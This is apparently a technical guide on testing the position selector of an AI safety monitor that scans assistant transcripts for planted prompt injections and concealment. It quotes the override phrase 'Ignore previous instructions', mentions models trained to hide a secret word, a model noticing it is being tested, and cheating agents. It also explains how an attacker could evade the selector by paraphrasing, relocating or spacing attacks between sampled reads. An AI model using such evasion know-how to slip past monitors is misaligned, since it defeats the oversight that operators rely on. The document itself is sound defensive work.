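Before relying on a selector, a builder has to measure its recall, the reader's detection rate and the false-alarm rate. An acceptance test can go in this order:

1. Collect harmful transcripts and find the evidence positions in each.
2. Fix the budget, target output, scoring formula and threshold.
3. Measure selector recall on transcripts that played no part in those choices.
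4. On a sample, compare the monitor's verdicts with those of the same reader given every position.

### Planting the evidence

The easiest way to get a harmful transcript with a known threat is to insert an attack into an ordinary one. The builder then knows where the harmful words are, but attention may have moved the evidence to other positions. To find it, the builder runs the reader at every position of the transcript, then does the same on a clean copy, where harmless text of the same length replaces the attack. A position counts as evidence if the reader detects the threat there only in the harmful copy. Without the clean copy, a system message that the reader always flags as suspicious would be counted as evidence. For 300 pairs of 1,000-position transcripts, a verbalizer would write about 78 million tokens, so it is practical to run this test once but not after every small change.

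An attack spread over several turns has no single inserted passage, so the replacement and replay procedure of Subramanian and colleagues is a better way to label it. They also kept negative controls, which were passages whose replacement changed the unsafe score by less than 0.15. Replay confirmed only 1,172 of their 5,850 annotated passages as evidence, and most of the others remained unvalidated. A test set labelled by appearance alone could therefore contain many passages with no proven effect.

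*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a related test for text classifiers. The tester plants a word that gives away the answer, confirms that the trained model relies on it, and checks whether the attribution method ranks it near the top. Confirming that the model relies on the planted word helps diagnose a gradient method. A monitor's test set should also include attacks the model ignored.

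Obvious attacks make the test too easy. Torrielli and colleagues compared five ways of planting an instruction. On Gemma-3-12B, relevant descriptions were 24 percentage points more common inside the planted text than around it when the attack began "Ignore previous instructions". The difference was only 17 points when the attacker simply added an instruction.

The plants also need to cover each kind of threat separately. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) studied models trained to hide a secret word. In three of the four base models, positions that revealed the word tended not to reveal that the model was concealing something. A selector could therefore pass a test on one of these signals and still miss the other. For each kind of threat, the builder should vary the attack's position, length, wording and number of copies.

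Harmless transcripts that resemble attacks also belong in the test set, because they show how the threshold handles difficult cases. MTAG-Probe, trained by Subramanian and colleagues, wrongly flagged 5.5% of ordinary harmless conversations but 20.4% of 587 harmless ones written to be difficult.

### Fixing the budget and counting misses

The builder should set the budget before seeing any results, because otherwise they may be tempted to keep raising it until the selector passes. Torrielli and colleagues found that the share of useful readings hardly changed with the budget. For their structural ranker, it stayed between 45% and 49% whether the ranker chose one position, eight positions, 1% of the transcript or 10%. They conclude that the available compute can determine the budget. But recall rises with the budget, so the builder has to check that recall is high enough at the budget their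 compute allows.

The detection formula determines how much recall the selector needs. In the earlier example, 90% detection required recall of at least 94.7%, so the selector could miss at most 5.3% of attacks.

A test on a finite sample can't establish the miss rate exactly. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no misses in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

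$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 300 cases without a miss, that is about 1%. The same reasoning covers tests with some misses:

| Misses in 300 planted cases | Upper limit on the miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 2.6% |
| 9 | 5.2% |
| 10 | 5.6% |

With a limit of 5.3%, the selector can miss at most nine times and still pass. Smaller tests estimate the miss rate less precisely. Two human annotators each listed the essential turns in 117 conversations, and in 116 of them MTAG-Probe chose at least one turn from each list, though not necessarily the same turn. The 95% interval for this success rate ran from 95.3% to 99.8%, so the miss rate could still have been as high as 4.7%.

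These limits assume that the cases are independent. Suppose the 300 cases are ten variations on each of 30 templates, and the selector either finds all ten or misses all ten. The test then has only 30 independent results, and a perfect score is consistent with a miss rate of up to 9.5%. Related cases should also stay together when the builder divides the data into tuning and test sets, as they do in the data of Subramanian and colleagues.

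More importantly, the limit applies only to threats like those planted. MTAG-Probe detected 78.6% of the unsafe conversations in its own test set, but only 45.2%, 33.1% and 16.8% of those in three collections from other sources. A larger sample from the original source would have made the first figure more precise, but would not have revealed the lower detection rates on the other collections.

### Comparing with a reader that sees everything

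Selector recall measures whether evidence reaches the reader, but not whether the verdict is right. For that, the builder runs the same reader on every position of a sample of transcripts, with a threshold that gives the same false-positive rate. Here is an invented result for 300 harmful transcripts:

| | Monitor with selection flags it | Monitor with selection misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading everything flags it | 250 | 26 |
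| Reading everything misses it | 5 | 19 |

Selection made the result worse in the 26 transcripts in the top right. The 19 in the bottom right probably need a better reader. Selection helped in the other five, perhaps by leaving out text that obscured the threat. Such improvements can be large. One version of Karvonen and colleagues' activation oracles found a hidden word 4.4% of the time when it read the full sequence and 21.6% when it read one well-chosen position.

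Overall, selection loses 21 of the 300 detections, or seven percentage points. This loss is unlikely to be due to chance. The two monitors disagree on 31 transcripts, which split 26 to 5, and an exact McNemar test uses only these. If selection made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen about once in 5,000 tests.

### Controls at the same budget

A recall of 95% sounds good until random positions reach 96%. The gradient selector should compete with four controls on the same transcripts:

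| Control | What it means if the gradient selector does worse |
|---|---|
| Random positions | The scores point away from the evidence, and the builder should drop the selector |
| An even grid | The selector bunches its choices in a few places and leaves long stretches unread |
| The structural ranker | The layout of the transcript predicts the evidence better, so the backward pass is wasted |
| A trained selector | Labelled examples contain information that the gradient doesn't capture |

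The builder can calculate the result for random positions. With $e$ evidence positions among $n$ and a budget of $k$, random choice finds at least one with probability

$$1 - \binom{n-e}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

A selector can tie with random choice for two reasons. If a random selection almost always includes evidence of the threat, no selector could do much better. If it rarely does, the selector's scores contain no useful information about the threat.

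Giving every method the same number of positions still favours the gradient selector, because the other methods don't need a backward pass. For 1,000 positions, one gradient takes about 2,000 token-passes, which is enough compute for 15 more verbalizer descriptions. A fair comparison therefore gives random choice, the grid and the structural ranker 65 positions each, and the gradient selector 50. The comparison with the structural ranker should also include attacks in unusual places.

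Another control is to shuffle the labels that mark which positions are relevant. If a selector still scores well, the evaluation contains a mistake. When Torrielli and colleagues did this, AUROC fell to between 0.490 and 0.509, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

### Changes that shouldn't affect the result

The builder should repeat the recall measurement after each of these changes:

| Change | Result to look for |
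|---|---|
| Another reasonable baseline | Recall stays above the requirement |
| A reworded target, such as a different agreeing sentence | Recall stays above the requirement |
| A paraphrase of the attack | Recall stays above the requirement |
| Randomised weights | Recall falls clearly |

Even a selector trained for the task can perform much worse on paraphrased text. When Subramanian and colleagues reworded the users' turns, MTAG-Probe's F1 for finding evidence turns fell from 61.9 to 46.9. The correlation between its turn rankings before and after the rewording was only 0.419. Its F1 within turns fell much less, from 91.4 to 88.0.

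The builder shouldn't deploy the selector if paraphrasing the attack or moving it to another part of the transcript lowers recall below the requirement. An attacker can easily make either change and keep trying until one works.

If the selector does badly with another baseline, the builder should investigate first, because the attacker doesn't choose the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends checking that the two runs explain the same output in the same units, then comparing their baselines, then measuring each run's numerical error against a run that uses more compute. If recall still depends heavily on the baseline after these checks, the builder needs a reason from outside the test set to prefer one baseline. If recall is unchanged with randomised weights, the builder should replace the selector with a structural ranker.

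### Repairs that read more text

The simplest way to improve low recall is to read more positions. A typical verbalizer uses 130 tokens per position, and every extra reading is another chance for a false alarm. Reading more positions works well when the evidence ranks just below the cut-off, but not when saturation has pushed it to the bottom of the ranking.

Combining two scores is sometimes a better use of compute. On three of Torrielli and colleagues' secret-word models, the best single signal's top-ranked position was never relevant, while a combined pair's top-ranked position was relevant in 59%, 63% and 77% of transcripts. On the fourth model, the pair's top-ranked position was relevant in only 1%.

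The monitor can also read the neighbours of each selected position. Including two positions on each side of 50 selected ones raises the number of readings from 50 to up to 250, and a verbalizer's output from 6,500 tokens to up to 32,500. For a guard model that reads text, the extra words take very little compute and may turn an unintelligible fragment into a sentence. With a verbalizer, neighbours may not help at all. In the blackmail scenario, descriptions of the positions right next to the model's remark about being tested didn't mention its suspicion.

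Selecting whole turns avoids the need to find exact words. Subramanian and colleagues tested how much exact words matter by deleting 15% of the user's words and checking whether MTAG-Probe changed its verdict from "unsafe" to "safe":

| Words deleted | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|
| The highest-ranked words | 48.4% |
| Random stretches in the same turns | 44.0% |
| Random words anywhere | 11.2% |

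At a budget of 20%, the first two methods were almost level, at 49.5% and 49.2%, so most of the benefit evidently comes from choosing the right turn. The experiment measured how deleting text changed MTAG-Probe's own verdict, which is only indirect evidence about what a separate reader would detect. A guard model can read a 300-token turn with about 300 token-passes, while a verbalizer would have to write 39,000 tokens, so this repair mostly suits text readers.

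### Training a selector on labels

A selector can be trained on examples that don't mark the evidence positions. HaMI, a 2025 method from *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*, is trained with one label per answer, for whether the answer contains a made-up claim. A small two-layer network scores each token based on its hidden state. For an answer of $l$ tokens, HaMI averages the $k$ highest scores, where $k = \lfloor l/10 \rfloor + 1$.

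Let $S_{\text{false}}$ be this average for an answer with a hallucination, $S_{\text{true}}$ the average for a correct answer, and $s_i$ the score of token $i$. Training minimises

$$1 - S_{\text{false}} + S_{\text{true}} + \text{the squared differences } (s_i - s_{i-1})^2.$$

The first three terms raise the highest scores in false answers and lower the highest scores in correct ones. The last term keeps neighbouring tokens' scores similar. Choosing tokens and detecting hallucinations are therefore one task, so the network learns to choose tokens that help it classify answers correctly.

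With 2,000 question-answer pairs from each dataset for training, HaMI got these AUROCs:

| Model and questions | First token | Second to last | Last token | HaMI's selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Trivia QA | 0.849 | 0.878 | 0.890 | **0.897** |
| Llama, SQuAD | 0.774 | 0.778 | 0.804 | **0.826** |
| Mistral, Trivia QA | 0.844 | 0.849 | 0.873 | **0.903** |
| Mistral, SQuAD | 0.799 | 0.807 | 0.825 | **0.837** |

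Selecting tokens improves on using the last token by just under two points on average. HaMI also scales the hidden states by a measure of how consistently the model answers when asked several times, and this contributes about three points, more than the selection does. The answers averaged only 10 to 17.5 tokens, so HaMI usually selected two tokens, and the last token could easily hold information about the whole answer. The benefit of selection may be larger in long transcripts, but these results can't show that.

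When HaMI was trained on one set of questions and tested on another, its performance fell by at most 4.5%. However, all four sets consist of factual questions, and moving between threats or models can be harder. Torrielli and colleagues chose signals using labels from some models and applied them to another. The average AUROC within transcripts was 0.802 for planted instructions but 0.470 for lies, which is worse than chance. A trained selector should therefore have to pass a test on each model and threat before it is relied on.

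Changing the unit of text may be less of a problem. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained their attention-based selector by removing single tokens, and it also ranked sentences well.

HaMI's scoring network needs only a forward pass, so it takes less compute than a gradient selector. It is redundant if the reader is a probe, because a network that scores every position is already a probe. If the reader is a verbalizer, the network could choose which positions to describe. The planted transcripts can supply the training labels, as long as the builder keeps separate transcripts for the acceptance test.

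### A reserve of random reads

Every repair so far relies on a ranking or a trained model, and an attacker may find text that it scores badly. A reserve of randomly chosen positions doesn't have this weakness, provided the attacker can't predict the random numbers.

Suppose a transcript has 1,000 positions, 20 of which are evidence positions, and the monitor reads 50 at random. Each reading has a 98% chance of missing the evidence, so the chance of finding at least one evidence position is about

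$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%.$$

Never reading the same position twice raises this very slightly, to 64.5%. The result depends strongly on how common the evidence is:

| Evidence positions in 1,000 | 10 random reads | 50 random reads |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 22% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% |
| 100 | 65% | 99% |

If the selector alone has a recall of 90%, adding 50 random reads raises it to about $1 - 0.10 \times 0.36 = 96.4\%$. This assumes that the transcripts the selector misses have as many evidence positions as the others, which may be optimistic. If the monitor already reads 50 positions, the random reads double the verbalizer's work.

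Spreading out the random reads can help without adding any reads. The monitor divides the transcript into 50 blocks of 20 positions and reads one random position in each. The chance of finding at least one of the 20 evidence positions rises to about 83% on average if they are consecutive, but stays at about 64% if they are scattered across different blocks. Reading every 20th position would always hit an unbroken run of 20, but an attacker who knew the pattern could place shorter passages between the reads.

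### What the reporting checklist covers

The builder should publish or file enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, from July 2026, proposes a checklist of ten items for studies that use attribution. It presents the list as a proposal, not as an agreed standard. Most of the items are useful for a selector, though some need changing:

| Checklist item | Use for a selector |
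|---|---|
| Model and target output | Essential |
| Units of text and treatment of scores | Essential, including the layer, the handling of signs and any filter for punctuation |
| Baseline | Needed for integrated gradients and similar methods |
| Meaning of absence, or the changes used to test the input | Needed for path methods and removal tests |
| Path or sampling design | Needed for path methods and random removal |
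| Mathematical properties satisfied | Little use, since a baseline that hides the evidence can still satisfy completeness |
| Approximation error and random seeds | Essential, because small errors can change the top $k$ |
| Randomisation test | Useful if it reports how many selected positions stay the same |
| Faithfulness and stability | Stability is essential, but selector recall matters more than faithfulness |
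| Known failure modes | Essential, with the attacks that each one could hide |

The randomisation item illustrates the difference between explanation and selection. In one of the checklist's worked examples, a credit-risk model passes because the cosine similarity between the two sets of scores is below 0.1. Someone building a selector needs to know how many of the top positions are the same in both sets, and the cosine similarity doesn't establish that.

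The checklist omits the budget, selector recall, the reader, the threshold and the monitor's false-positive rate. It also omits a comparison with reading everything and rules for what to do when the selector can't be trusted. Someone could truthfully complete all ten items for the toy selector with the baseline $(1, 0, 0)$, and the selector could still hide both harmful phrases. A selector's report should add the missing items and the number and kinds of planted attacks.

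### What to log and when to read everything

For each transcript, the monitor should log the versions of the model, selector, reader and threshold, the number of positions, and which ones it read. For each position, it should record the attribution score, whether the position came from the ranking or the random reserve, and the reader's output.

The reserve then gives a running estimate of how many attacks the selector misses. Suppose that in one month, 16 confirmed attacks were found only through the reserve. If the reserve finds evidence 64% of the time and the reader always recognises it, the selector probably missed about $16/0.64 = 25$ attacks, nine of which the monitor didn't catch.

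Reading a random 1% of transcripts in full is a useful extra check. With a verbalizer and 1,000-position transcripts, it adds an average of 1,300 token-passes per transcript to the 8,500 that a single-gradient selector with a 5% budget requires, an increase of about 15%. But it finds misses slowly because attacks are rare. If one transcript in 1,000 contains an attack and the selector misses 5% of attacks, 10,000 full readings would include an average of only 0.5 missed attacks. Sending new planted attacks with their actions disabled through the live monitor each month tests the selector much faster.

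The monitor should stop relying on selection and read the whole transcript when:

- the transcript is so short that selection saves little;
- the assistant is about to do something hard to undo, such as sending passwords;
- the transcript is longer than those in the acceptance test, or contains a new language, tool or format;
- the model, chat template or selector has changed since the last test;
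- the scores are invalid, or so many are equal that the order is arbitrary;
- the random reserve finds evidence that the selected positions didn't reveal.

An alarm that comes only from the reserve is a reason to read that transcript in full. If such alarms become more common than expected from the acceptance test, the monitor should read every transcript in full until the builder has found the cause and repeated the test.

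Reading everything with a verbalizer may take too much compute for a busy service. A guard model that reads the full text is a fallback that needs less compute and may notice different things. In *Eliciting hidden knowledge from monitors with NLAs*, a classifier that used verbalizer descriptions caught some cheating agents that a classifier using the monitor's written reasoning missed, though the reverse happened more often. If no full reading is possible in time, the assistant should wait for a person's approval before any action that is hard to undo.
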